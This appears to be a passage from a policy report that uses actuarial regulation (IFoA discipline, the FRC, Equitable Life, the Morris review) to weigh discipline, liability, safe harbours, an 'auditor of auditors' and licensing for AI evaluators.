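The case manager then sends the Chief Actuary a case report, which sets out the allegation and the evidence but makes no recommendation. She can comment on it before a panel sees it. If she admits the misconduct earlier, the case manager can offer her a disciplinary order, which is an agreed finding and penalty.

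### Panels, penalties and appeals

An Adjudication Panel considers the case report in private and decides whether there is a *prima facie* case, which means that on first examination there appears to be enough evidence of misconduct. The panel can dismiss the case, send it to a tribunal, or invite the actuary to accept a finding of misconduct. If she refuses, the case goes to a tribunal.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | Heaviest penalty for a current member |
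|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment Panel | One IFoA member and one lay person | Could the complaint amount to misconduct, and could anyone prove it? | None |
| Disciplinary order | The actuary agrees; one IFoA member and one lay person approve | Is the agreed outcome suitable? | Fine, retraining or supervised practice |
| Adjudication Panel | At least three people | Is there a *prima facie* case? | Fine of up to £7,500, retraining or supervised practice, if she accepts |
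| Disciplinary Tribunal | At least three people | Is misconduct proved? | Expulsion for up to five years |
| Appeal Tribunal | A new panel | Was the decision wrong on a permitted ground? | Can confirm, change or cancel the decision |

The £7,500 limit comes from the IFoA's *About Adjudication Panels* (2023).

The IFoA's *Disciplinary Tribunal Panel Regulations* (2023) make tribunal hearings public unless there is good reason for privacy. The IFoA has to prove the facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely than not to be true. Each side can call witnesses and question the other's. If the tribunal finds the facts proved, it decides separately whether they amount to misconduct. The Chief Actuary might, for instance, admit that she left out the slow courts but argue that she reasonably thought they would make no difference.

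A tribunal can also reprimand or fine her, attach conditions to her membership, suspend it for up to two years, or bar her from holding a practising certificate for up to five years. If it expelled her, she could return only by persuading a readmission panel that she was fit to do so.

Either side has 28 days to seek an appeal, which goes ahead only if an assessor thinks there is an arguable case. An expulsion applies in the meantime, but the actuary need not pay a fine until the appeal is over.

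The IFoA announces tribunal hearings in advance, naming the member and summarising the allegations, so the member's reputation could suffer some damage before the tribunal decides the case. It normally publishes findings of misconduct too. In recent cases it planned to keep a reprimand on its website for as little as a year and a four-year exclusion for the full four years.

The cost of a hearing can exceed the fine. A member who accepts a disciplinary order pays £300 in costs, but one Fellow who went to a tribunal over offensive social media posts had to pay £13,603.75 in costs and a £2,000 fine. This difference gives members a reason to accept an order, which saves everyone time in clear cases but may also persuade people with a reasonable defence to accept a finding they could have fought.

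Lay people often outnumber actuaries on these panels, though the rules require only one lay member. Of seven three-person panels that sat between May 2025 and July 2026, six had a lay majority. The exception, an IFoA *Adjudication Panel Meeting* (2025), had two actuaries. All seven had a lay chair. A lay majority makes it harder for the profession to protect its own members, but in a technical case the lay members may depend heavily on the only actuary on the panel.

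### Public-interest cases and the American board

The FRC takes over a case that raises important issues affecting the public interest in the UK if there are reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct. A case would probably qualify if the Chief Actuary's silence had helped to bring down a large insurer, but probably not if it involved a mistake in a report for one divorcing couple.

The IFoA can refer a case to the FRC's Conduct Committee at several points before an Adjudication Panel decides it, and the committee can take up a case without a referral. Under the IFoA's *FRC Regulations*, members have the same duty to cooperate with the FRC. The IFoA must enforce the result as if its own panel had reached it.

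In the United States, different bodies investigate actuaries and penalise them. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), which began work in 1992, serves several American actuarial organisations. It looks into complaints, appoints investigators and holds hearings. It can then dismiss a complaint, counsel the actuary privately, or recommend a reprimand, suspension or expulsion. Only the organisations that admitted the actuary can impose a penalty.

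The ABCD also answers confidential questions from actuaries who are unsure what their code requires, and receives many more of these than complaints. The IFoA has a separate helpdesk, which received 23 queries in its first nine and a half months. Such advice can prevent misconduct, but an actuary might hesitate to describe her doubts to the body that could later investigate her.

The American arrangement would suit AI evaluation better than the British one in one respect. Several competing organisations already certify AI auditors, and none is likely to let a rival discipline its members. They might agree to share an investigating board and each keep the final decision on disciplining their own members. An evaluator could still escape discipline if her certifier ignored the board's recommendation, so the board would need the right to publish it.

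### Thirteen complaints in a year

The IFoA has more than 30,000 members but received only 13 complaints in the year to May 2025. These figures come from the IFoA's *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025*:

| | Year to May 2024 | Year to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 23 | 13 |
| From other actuaries | 17 | 4 |
| From the public | 2 | 5 |
| From employers | 0 | 1 |
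| Started by the IFoA | 4 | 3 |
| Complaints accepted for investigation | 10 | 8 |
| Cases before Adjudication Panels | 14 | 9 |
| Dismissed by those panels | 10 | 5 |
| Cases before tribunals | 10 | 4 |
| Misconduct found by tribunals | 8 | 4 |

Some of the cases that reached Adjudication Panels in the year to May 2025 had begun in earlier years. The panels sent one case straight to a tribunal and invited three members to accept a finding of misconduct, which two did. The four tribunal cases involved two people, because three were linked complaints about the same Fellow.

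A low number of complaints could mean that actuaries rarely misbehave or that few people report misconduct. The IFoA's *Regulatory Board Minutes* (2026) record that members thought employers were dealing with some problems internally. Most actuaries work for businesses, so the public seldom deals with them directly. The Board heard that employers were referring more cases and welcomed this as a sign that they took their professional obligations seriously.

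The IFoA does not publish average times, but its Disciplinary Committee expects Adjudication Panels to deliver written decisions within 21 days of a hearing (*Disciplinary Committee Minutes*, 2025).

The time a case takes varies widely. One member reported his own fraud convictions in October 2025 and admitted the charges, and the tribunal heard his case almost ten months later, in July 2026. A simpler case, over documents that a Fellow emailed to himself, ended in an agreed order in under five months. In a contested case about altered degree documents, the tribunal sat in May 2025 and the appeal ended a year later. The three linked complaints about social media posts, which came under an older version of the scheme, have case numbers from 2021, and the tribunal heard them in April 2025.

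Some evidence suggests that the current scheme is faster. Simpson and Heath (2025), in *Annual Report of the Disciplinary Committee*, report that a committee member checked ten closed files and thought the new rules were improving timescales. The sample is small, and the report gives no before-and-after figures.

A full review of the scheme was due in 2026. According to the IFoA's *Disciplinary Committee Minutes* (2026), the committee decided in March to carry it out at its autumn meeting. No findings have appeared yet. The committee planned to look at efficiency, timeliness, outcomes and the experience of people who use the scheme. The published themes do not include how much bad work never leads to a complaint. The IFoA could investigate that by asking employers how many serious errors they had dealt with internally.

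### What the published cases are about

The IFoA's *Determinations* page lists nine cases for 2025, and at least five more followed between March and July 2026. The table below counts each case once, in the year of its first panel decision or order, and groups cases by the main conduct alleged. Where the list gives only a name and a date, the classification relies on matching the case to the anonymous summaries in the caseload report.

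| Main conduct | 2025 | 2026, to July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam misconduct, including false exemption claims | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dishonesty or breach of trust at work | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Private conduct | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Faulty technical work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The classification of three of the private cases is uncertain. In one, an order followed a guilty plea, probably to an offence outside work. Another appears to be a conviction for breach of the peace. The third involved false documents used to seek insurance, which might have been connected with the member's job. Even if the uncertain and unclassified cases belong in other rows, faulty technical work is unlikely to account for more than three of the 14 cases.

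The table greatly understates exam misconduct, because the IFoA deals with most of it under separate assessment rules. The Actuaries Institute reported 16 findings of exam misconduct against its own members in July 2026 alone. The table also leaves out complaints that panels dismissed.

The category of misconduct at work is slightly broader than dishonesty. In both cases, members sent their employer's documents outside the company around the time they left. An IFoA *Disciplinary Order* (2026) treated one of these cases as a breach of integrity and confidentiality. The Fellow, who had deleted the files and gained nothing from them, received a reprimand.

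The cases about private conduct vary widely in seriousness. In the IFoA's *Disciplinary Tribunal Panel Hearing* (2026), a former Fellow received a four-year exclusion for fraud involving a council flat. An IFoA *Adjudication Panel Meeting* (2026) considered an allegation of sexual assault on a train. In a separate IFoA *Disciplinary Order* (2026), a student accepted a reprimand for being drunk at a sports ground. Fraud is clearly much more relevant than drunkenness at a match to whether a person's signature can be trusted, and a new profession for AI evaluators could reasonably leave such drunkenness to the courts.

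Private offences probably dominate because they are easy to find and prove. Members must report their own convictions, and a criminal court's findings count as conclusive proof of the facts. Before a poor actuarial report can lead to a penalty, somebody has to notice the fault, decide it is worth a complaint and show that it was more than an ordinary mistake.

The caseload report describes three complaints about technical errors, all in reports on dividing a couple's pensions at divorce. One former member accepted a reprimand and a £2,000 fine after making errors and failing to take responsibility for them. An Adjudication Panel dismissed the second case. An Assessment Panel rejected the third because the alleged errors could not amount to misconduct even if proved.

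It makes sense that these complaints came from divorces, where each spouse could lose money if the report is wrong and each has a lawyer who will read it. Hardly any policyholders read a motor insurer's reserving report, so an equally bad mistake there is less likely to lead to a complaint. An AI evaluation is much more like the reserving report, because the developer usually wants a favourable result and the people at risk seldom see the evidence.

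Panels can deal with technical work when it reaches them. The Actuaries Institute describes an Australian case in which a tribunal found that a member had taken too little care in scoping, preparing and communicating a report, and had not clearly separated professional advice from personal opinion. The member received a reprimand and had to consult a peer adviser. The tribunal could make these criticisms without doing the analysis itself.

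### An evaluator who leaves out the bad results

Suppose an evaluator runs 12 series of tests to see whether a model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. The model stays below the developer's danger threshold in nine and exceeds it in three. She writes up only the nine and reports that the model is safe to release. A hospital relies on her report when it buys the system. How far could a disciplinary scheme like the IFoA's hold her to account?

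It would first need a standard that she had breached. An actuary who did the same would have to answer under TAS 100 for the missing data and under the Actuaries' Code for a misleading report. The evaluator might have breached her contract, or ISACA's ethics code if she held one of its certificates. AEF-1 deals with her independence, and the British consortium's code of ethics is unfinished and will be voluntary.

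A panel could compare an evaluator with competent colleagues. Evaluators disagree about how much testing is enough, but few would defend hiding results that contradict an evaluation's conclusion.

The panel would have to hear her reasons. If somebody had switched off the model's safeguards by mistake during those three series, she might have been justified in setting the results aside, but she should still have disclosed that she did so. She might instead claim that she picked nine series at random to keep the report short. There are 220 ways to choose nine series out of 12, and only one leaves out all three bad results. The panel could confidently reject chance as an explanation, but it would still need other evidence to decide whether she meant to deceive anyone.

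*Finding someone to complain* would be harder. Anyone would have the right to complain, but the hospital doesn't know the three series exist. The developer might know, but it has no reason to object to a favourable report. A complaint would most likely come from a colleague who had seen the full results. The disciplinary body should also be able to start a case itself, as the IFoA can, if an inspector or a journalist found the missing tests.

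The panel would then need the test logs. If she were a member, she would have to hand over her own notes, and any colleagues who were members would have to answer questions. But the logs might be on the developer's computers and covered by a confidentiality agreement. An IFoA tribunal can order one side in a case to disclose documents to the other, but the developer would not be a party to the case.

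Missing logs could also hurt an innocent evaluator. If the developer had told her that the three series were invalid, she might need its records to prove that it had. Her contract should require the developer to keep the logs and release them in confidence to a disciplinary panel. The panel could hear that evidence in private and publish its conclusion.

Speed would matter more for AI evaluators than for actuaries, because a developer might replace a model several times in ten months. The disciplinary body would need something like the IFoA's interim orders, so that it could warn people relying on an evaluation report well before it decided whether to punish the evaluator.

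Finally, *exclusion* would have to cost her something. Suppose she earns £150,000 a year and a fifth of that comes from clients who insist on membership. If she could not replace those clients, a four-year exclusion would cost her £120,000. If the law reserved all her work for members, exclusion would cost her £600,000. With a one in 20 chance of being caught, her expected loss would be only £6,000 in the first case and £30,000 in the second. A large repeat contract from a grateful developer could easily be worth more than either.

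This suggests that a body with heavy penalties but no inspections would deter very little.

### Suing instead

At present, anyone harmed by the report would have to go to court. The developer could sue the evaluator for breach of contract but has little reason to, because it got the answer it wanted. The hospital has no contract with the evaluator. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords decided that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who relied on its accounts when buying shares. The hospital might do better if it could show that the evaluator knew it would rely on her report for this particular purchase.

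An injured patient might have a stronger claim, since courts are generally more willing to compensate people for physical harm than for financial loss. But the patient would have to show that an honest report would have prevented the injury, and the hospital might have bought the system anyway.

An evaluation can also cause harm directly. Suppose AI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers, and a state sued the developer that ran the test. Because the case would be against the developer, even a win for the state might not settle whether the people who designed the test were competent to run another.

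Lawsuits can compensate victims, which discipline can't, but they are a clumsy way to regulate evaluators. They normally start after harm has occurred, and a settlement may keep the facts secret. If an evaluator hid three bad results and the model happened to cause no damage, the evaluator would have nothing to fear from a lawsuit, but a disciplinary panel could still act on the omission.

### Safe harbours

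A developer might sue evaluators for testing its system without permission or publishing what they found, and someone harmed by a system might sue them for wrongly reporting that it was safe. Proposals for a safe harbour, which protects evaluators who act in good faith and keep to stated conditions, do not always separate these two kinds of lawsuit.

The case for protection is strong for the first kind. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults. Without this promise, a developer can threaten legal action against the people who find faults. The threat may work even if the developer would lose in court, because a university researcher can seldom afford to defend a lawsuit.

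For the second kind, full liability could drive away careful evaluators along with careless ones. Suppose an evaluator charges £200,000 for an assessment, and a model she clears has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing £1 billion of damage for which she is liable. Her expected liability is £1 million, five times her fee. Insurance would cost at least as much, so she would have to charge far more or turn down the work. A firm with few assets might accept the work anyway and go bankrupt if the damage occurred.

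The FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity has the opposite problem. A licensed verifier could be careless and face almost no consequences if officials hesitated to revoke its licence, perhaps because too few other verifiers could replace it.

A cap on damages would be a better compromise. If the evaluator's liability stopped at £5 million, the same one-in-1,000 risk would have an expected cost of £5,000. She could insure against the risk and add the cost to her fee. British company auditors can already agree a limit with their clients if the shareholders approve it and it is fair and reasonable. A cap for AI evaluators would need legislation to bind outsiders such as the hospital, because they are not parties to the contract.

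The cap should depend on conditions that are easy to check: the evaluator must keep complete records, disclose every test she ran on the question and cooperate with any investigation. An honest evaluator who missed a danger would still be covered, but the one who left out three series of tests would not, and the hospital or an injured patient could claim the full amount from her. The cap should apply only to lawsuits, so that a disciplinary panel could still exclude an evaluator for serious carelessness.

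Victims would bear some of the cost of this arrangement if they could sue only the evaluator. The developer should therefore remain fully liable for its own part in the harm. It built the system, earned the revenue from it, and can usually pay more than the people it hired to test it.

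## Who oversees the professional body

For more than a century, British actuaries wrote their own standards and disciplined their own members. They accepted outside oversight in 2005 (Instance, *A New Era In Regulation For The UK Actuarial Profession*). By then, the near-collapse of Equitable Life had shown the danger of leaving a powerful actuary's work unchecked.

### What Equitable Life promised

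Equitable Life sold pension policies that earned a yearly bonus, which the society could not take back once declared. When a customer retired, the society could add a final bonus of any size it chose. Many older policies also carried a guaranteed annuity rate, which fixed the minimum income that the customer's savings would buy at retirement.

The guarantee became expensive as interest rates fell and people lived longer. According to one warning quoted by the Equitable Life Inquiry, the guaranteed rate was up to 20 per cent above the society's current rate.

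Suppose a customer retires with £80,000 in savings and yearly bonuses, and the society has led her to expect a final bonus of £20,000. The current annuity rate is 10 per cent and her guaranteed rate is 12 per cent.

| Calculation | Income a year |
|---|---|
| Current rate, full final bonus | £100,000 × 10% = £10,000 |
| Guaranteed rate, final bonus cut to £3,333 | £83,333 × 12% = £10,000 |
| Guaranteed rate, full final bonus | £100,000 × 12% = £12,000 |

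Equitable Life cut the final bonus of customers who used the guarantee, so they gained nothing from it. Its managers had adopted this policy by 1983, according to Professional Adviser's *Key findings from the Penrose Report*. In 2000 the House of Lords ruled that the society could not do this. An income of £12,000 would cost £120,000 to provide at current rates, so the customer in the example would take £20,000 more than the society had set aside for her. Equitable Life was a mutual with no shareholders, so other policyholders had to cover the difference, including those without a guarantee.

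### Why the society could not afford it

The judgment led to claims of about £1.5 billion against a fund of £32 billion. Lord Penrose, the Scottish judge the government appointed to investigate, thought claims of this size should not have brought the society down. According to a minister's summary of the Penrose report (Hansard, 2004), the society had already weakened itself by paying bonuses its assets could not support.

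If ten policyholders each own £100,000 of a £1 million fund, and three retire with £110,000 each, the other seven are left with about £95,700 each. Penrose calculated that overpayments of this kind had cost the fund £1.8 billion by the end of 2000. The society's new management disputed that the overpayments explained the cuts it made to policies in July 2001.

The problem did not show in the official solvency figures. Insurers did not have to hold reserves for final bonuses, because these were discretionary. An insurer could therefore look solvent while its customers expected more than it could pay. Equitable Life also made its position look stronger with an accounting adjustment that Penrose thought the regulations did not allow.

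Equitable Life then bought reinsurance against the cost of the guarantees. Christopher Headdon, its Appointed Actuary at the time, wrote a side letter recording that the contract would end if claims exceeded £100 million. The regulators did not see the letter, and Penrose found that they would have given the society less credit for the reinsurance if they had. He did not comment on what Headdon intended.

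### What the actuaries and the regulators missed

Roy Ranson became Appointed Actuary in 1982 and also became chief executive in 1991. Penrose found that Ranson had not told the board about decisions management made between 1983 and 1993 to recover the cost of the guarantees from final bonuses. The non-executive directors depended on him so completely that they had almost no influence over the society's actuarial management. Policyholders heard nothing about the bonus policy until 1996. Penrose left it to the courts and Ranson's professional body to decide whether Ranson had breached his duties.

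The outside checks were weak too. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) explains that the Appointed Actuary certified his own calculation of a life insurer's liabilities, which neither the auditors nor another actuary had to review. A professional standard had prevented actuaries from criticising fellow Appointed Actuaries. The Government Actuary's Department, which advised the insurance regulators, challenged Equitable Life's managers but failed to follow up its concerns properly.

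Penrose put most of the blame on the society and called the regulatory failures secondary. He attributed these failures to the light-touch system that Parliament and ministers had wanted. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, was harder on the regulators in 2008. She found that they and GAD had known about the bonus policy but had not considered what it might lead to. According to Life Insurance International, she did not consider these to be failures of the system. The government accepted one of her main criticisms, over the reinsurance, according to Insurance Day's *Finite regulation failed at Equitable*.

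They also differed on how much the society had told the regulators. Penrose said it had not properly disclosed the guarantees, while Abraham said its earlier returns had disclosed them fully. Both could be right about different years. In any case, the regulators knew enough to ask harder questions, so better disclosure alone would not have been enough.

### Why Morris chose the FRC

On the day it published the Penrose report, the government announced that Sir Derek Morris would review the whole actuarial profession. Morris concluded that self-regulation had failed to protect the public, though he had no reason to doubt that most actuaries were skilled and honest. Professional standards were weak or ambiguous, people thought commercial interests influenced them, and nobody actively checked whether members complied.

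Penrose had already criticised the profession for seeking consensus when it wrote guidance. As a result, the guidance tended towards the least demanding standard that members could agree on and left individual actuaries a great deal of discretion.

The market did not make up for this. Clients put less than 10 per cent of actuarial contracts out to tender each year, and many admitted they did not scrutinise the advice they received. Morris also thought actuaries had promised too much. Clients wanted certainty about the future, and actuaries often appeared to provide it.

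Morris considered three ways to regulate the profession:

- *Continued self-regulation* was unlikely to restore public confidence.
- *Full statutory regulation* could use the existing insurance and pensions regulators, but they might treat actuaries differently and would not cover those who worked elsewhere. A new regulator just for actuaries seemed too expensive for about 4,500 fully qualified practising members.
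- *Independent oversight* would leave most regulation to the profession while an outside body checked how well it was done.

He recommended independent oversight by the FRC, which already did a similar job for accountants. The FRC would set technical standards, and the profession would continue to set ethical standards as long as the FRC thought this appropriate. The two bodies that later merged to form the IFoA, then known jointly as the Actuarial Profession, had supported the idea in their response to his interim report.

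The new system was cheap. Actuaries, pension schemes and insurers shared its £1.7 million cost, according to Professional Pensions. If actuaries alone had paid, the cost would have been about £380 per practising member.

One of Morris's recommendations is still only partly in place two decades later. Morris wanted the FRC to check within two or three years that somebody was monitoring compliance and independently scrutinising actuaries' advice. Life insurance audits now include some such scrutiny, but the IFoA's thematic reviews and the FRC's own reviews still rely on volunteers.

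### The statutory regulator that never arrived

The second reform grew out of the regulation of auditors. After several large companies collapsed, Sir John Kingman reviewed the FRC in 2018, and the government decided to replace it with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). In *New actuarial regulation proposals welcome*, Gilpin, the IFoA's head of regulatory policy, stressed that the plans for actuaries came from the decision to replace the FRC, not from any particular problem with actuaries' work.

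In a March 2021 paper, the government proposed giving ARGA statutory oversight of the IFoA and the power to set legally binding technical standards. The IFoA (2021) reported that ARGA might also monitor compliance and penalise breaches. The government also considered applying the standards to firms as well as individuals. These changes would have provided some of the monitoring that Morris wanted.

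The IFoA accepted the principle but warned that some rules might bind its members and not other people doing the same work, according to Actuarial Post. Suppose a motor insurer employs an actuary and a data scientist to set prices, and a new law imposes inspections only on the actuary. Pricing needs no practising certificate, so she could give up her IFoA membership, keep her job, and avoid both the inspections and the IFoA's other rules. According to the IFoA (2022), the government accepted that year that deterring people from joining would be against the public interest, and agreed to regulate a defined list of activities.

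The risk is real, since some members had already resigned to be sure of avoiding TAS 100. But they resigned under the voluntary system, which reaches people mainly through their membership. A law that covered certain work regardless of who did it would remove the reason to resign. The IFoA's argument therefore counts against a badly drafted law more than against legislation in general. However, the line between actuarial work and ordinary data analysis is hard to draw, which the IFoA's chair, Lord Currie, gave as one of its concerns.

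The legislation was repeatedly delayed. In September 2025 the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament that it would come "when Parliamentary time allows", according to Parallel Parliament's *Actuaries* (2025). Five weeks later she wrote to the FRC that the legislation would no longer cover actuaries. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*, dates her letters to the FRC and the IFoA to 17 and 21 October 2025. The IFoA announced the decision on 17 December, and the Treasury did not publish the letters until 27 November 2026.

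In January 2026 the government abandoned the rest of the bill as well. ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reports that ministers wanted to spare large companies the cost and thought audit quality had improved. They still intend to put the FRC on a statutory footing at some point.

The IFoA welcomed the decision on actuaries and took some of the credit. It said a statute could have raised costs and made the profession less competitive. In its latest annual report, a member of its steering group describes several years of work to persuade the government. The IFoA may well have been right about the costs, but it was also arguing against a stronger supervisor for itself.

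The pensions blogger Tapper (2026), in *HMT gives actuaries ten out of ten*, complained of complacency. Tapper believes that pension schemes are transferring their obligations to insurers without a proper actuarial analysis of who gains and who loses. A regulator with the power to monitor compliance could have checked whether this was true.

### What the FRC can and cannot compel

The FRC's authority over the IFoA still rests on the memorandum the two signed in 2014. Rigby wrote to both bodies asking them to keep the arrangement, and accepted that the text might need revising. The IFoA's Regulatory Board discussed the negotiations in February 2026, when they were at an early stage, and redacted the details from its minutes. The annual report describes the work as continuing. No revised memorandum had appeared by early December 2026.

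| Subject | What the FRC can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Set them after consulting the IFoA and others | The memorandum binds only IFoA members |
| Ethical standards | Set its own if the IFoA's do not protect the public interest | It must first let the IFoA respond and fix the problem |
| The IFoA's regulation of members | Recommend changes | The IFoA can refuse if it gives written reasons for publication |
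| Technical guidance from the IFoA | Withhold agreement, or ask how the guidance supports FRC standards | The guidance is not mandatory |
| Public-interest misconduct | Investigate and bring disciplinary cases | This depends on a separate agreement with the IFoA |

The duty to publish reasons puts some pressure on a professional body, which would rather not explain in public why it rejected its overseer's advice. The duty applies only when the FRC makes a formal recommendation. In February the Regulatory Board considered an FRC report on the information professional bodies give their own boards. Members found the report constructive, agreed they had no formal duty to respond, and decided to acknowledge it.

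Either side can end the memorandum. It provides for six months' notice "as a matter of practicality and courtesy", which does not sound binding. The definition of misconduct attached to the 2014 text counted breaches of FRC standards only while a memorandum was in force, so the IFoA could have weakened its members' duty to follow those standards by ending the memorandum.

The IFoA has never seemed likely to leave the FRC's oversight. If it did, the government could legislate, and regulators might stop relying on its certificates. But the threat of legislation is less convincing now that ministers have spent seven years on a bill and dropped it, so the FRC is negotiating the new memorandum from a weaker position than it would have had in 2022.

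### An auditor of the auditors for AI

AI auditors have no professional body. Brundage and colleagues want a single organisation to do much of what the IFoA and the FRC do between them. They model it on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects company auditors, and call it an "auditor of auditors".

The idea has a longer history in research on algorithms. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of algorithms, including investigations after failures. In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues proposed an audit oversight board in *Outsider Oversight*, drawing on financial regulation and other fields. The same year Sasha Costanza-Chock and two colleagues, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, recommended that policymakers consider accrediting people who audit algorithms. This earlier work mostly dealt with systems such as hiring tools, which thousands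 of organisations use, whereas a body for frontier AI would oversee a few auditors with a small number of very powerful clients.

The new body would set baseline standards and check whether auditors met them. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines and refer serious cases to other authorities. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that it could settle disputes about what a developer may redact from a public report, which would have been useful to METR and Apollo Research this year.

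The body would be a private nonprofit, but governments would have the final say on its standards. Government approval would give the standards more legitimacy, and private status would let the body pay more than government salaries. Approving every change would be too slow, so it would make sense for governments to approve only the lasting, general goals that Brundage and colleagues want, and for the body to update the detailed practices itself.

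Brundage and colleagues say only that funding should come from diverse sources. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. A compulsory levy would be safer for AI too. If six developers each gave $10 million a year voluntarily, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by withdrawing.

A significant share of the board would come from outside both AI development and auditing. This is a sensible response to the clubbiness that Penrose found among actuaries, but outsiders may depend on the staff to explain technical questions, and the staff will often come from the industry. If the body needed 15 experienced inspectors and the field had only the 120 evaluators estimated earlier, the body would have to recruit an eighth of them.

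Many of those inspectors would later want jobs with the firms they had inspected. The PCAOB has had this problem. In 2018 American prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and KPMG partners over leaks to the firm about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors should apply at least as strictly to the people who inspect them.

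A professional body for AI evaluators should be protected from control by any one government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and approves its budget. PCAOB chairs lost their posts in 2021 and 2025, each time within months of a change of leadership at the commission. An AI body under similar control could come under pressure to be lenient with a developer that the government regarded as a national champion, or harsh with one it disliked.

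To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and let standards vary between countries. The two ideas conflict somewhat. Shared control makes it harder for one government to capture the body, but if standards vary, a developer can present an audit from the most lenient country as though it met the strictest test. A common minimum standard would help if the governments could agree on one.

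### How such a body would have handled Equitable Life

Some features of the proposal answer the failures at Equitable Life quite directly, while others would have made little difference.

| What went wrong | What an auditor of auditors would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The profession wrote vague standards by consensus | Standards from a board with outside members, approved by governments | Agreement on what good AI testing looks like |
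| Nobody independently checked the actuary's calculations | Inspections, including repeat audits | Enough qualified inspectors |
| Discipline waited for complaints | Inspections that could lead to fines or loss of accreditation | Similar powers over a developer's own testers |
| The society did not show regulators the side letter | A duty on auditors to open their files | A right to see the developer's files |
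| GAD raised doubts but did not pursue them | Public reports on the quality of audits | A duty to follow up each serious concern |

Inspection would have been the most useful. Penrose's account suggests that another competent actuary could have seen from the files that the society was paying out more than it could afford. The available evidence also indicates that inspection changes how auditors behave.

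A larger gap is that an auditor of auditors would regulate only the auditor, whereas at Equitable Life the company withheld the side letter. If an AI developer told its auditor that a safety monitor covered all internal use, while an internal memo exempted one research team, an inspector could read the auditor's entire file and never learn about the memo. To find it, the inspector would need a right to see the developer's own records, granted by law or at least by contract.

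The body could also repeat GAD's mistake. An inspector who had doubts about an audit might send a polite letter and accept a vague reply, especially if she hoped to work with the firm again. A rule like the FRC's on written reasons could help. The auditor would have to fix each serious problem or explain publicly why it hadn't, and the inspector would have to record why she had closed the case.

### Starting without a law

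A voluntary body could probably start much sooner than a statutory one. Morris reported in March 2005, and the FRC's Professional Oversight Board (2006) had published a report on the new arrangements by December 2006. The statutory plan that followed the Kingman review took seven years and produced nothing. If AI auditing had to wait as long, its rules would not arrive until the mid-2030s, and they would have to cover systems that nobody can describe today.

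Brundage and colleagues accept that legislation may be slow. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are, with reports at least every quarter. Customers and investors could then press developers to hire better auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect this pressure to reach its limits eventually.

The actuaries' experience is only partly encouraging for AI oversight, because the FRC could make an agreement with a professional body. That body could require thousands of members to follow FRC standards by changing its own rules. An AI oversight body would have to sign up each evaluator separately, and those with the most to hide could decline.

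Developers could solve this problem by promising to hire only auditors who accept inspection. The six companies in the White House Accord have to appoint auditors by 31 December, so they could write that requirement into the contracts, along with a clause giving inspectors access to the developer's records.

The notice period would matter more than it does for the IFoA. If an auditor could leave on six months' notice and an investigation took ten months, a guilty auditor could leave before the finding. The contract should therefore keep her bound, even after she leaves, by any investigation into work she did as a participant.

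The American electricity grid shows how a voluntary system can become compulsory. Power companies set up the organisation now called NERC in 1968, after a major blackout, and for decades its reliability standards were voluntary. In 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had broken those standards. Congress made compliance mandatory only after this second blackout, in 2005. Starting early was still useful, because NERC already had standards and staff when the law changed.

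A voluntary AI body could easily get stuck in the same way. Developers that already have a voluntary body can tell legislators that nothing more is needed, and the IFoA's success in 2025 suggests legislators may agree. Anyone negotiating the first contracts should assume the terms could still be in force in twenty years.

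## The case against a closed profession, and the alternatives

An oversight body loses its power over an evaluator who can resign and keep working. The law could fix this by creating a closed profession, in which only licensed people may evaluate AI systems, as in medicine. Legislators are already creating demand for official audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

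A ban could affect many people besides the few who audit frontier developers. The UK government estimates that AI assurance employs 12,500 people in Britain, not counting most of the academics and journalists who test AI systems without selling the results.

### What licensing does to price and quality

Most studies of occupational licensing find that it raises pay, and many find no improvement in quality. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared trips across the border between New York City and New Jersey, and studied Houston after it relaxed its rules. Uber assigns drivers largely by distance, so passengers get a licensed or an unlicensed driver more or less by chance. The paper found no consistent evidence that licensing improved trips. Houston's new drivers differed markedly in age and experience from those already licensed, but their ratings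 and driving were indistinguishable.

Research on home improvement has found a similar result. *Study*, from American Experiment, a think tank critical of licensing, summarises research on an online marketplace for hiring tradespeople. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more repeat use of the site.

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) finds that, across 44 countries, licensed workers earn 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable unlicensed ones. Some of that gap may reflect skills that the surveys didn't record. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* partly avoids this problem by comparing occupations within the same American state and year. It estimates that a 10 per cent rise in regulatory restrictions raises hourly wages by 3.3 per cent.

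If an AI evaluation cost £200,000, of which £150,000 was pay, a 19 per cent rise in pay would add £28,500. A frontier developer would hardly notice, but a hospital that wanted its own test of a diagnostic system might go without.

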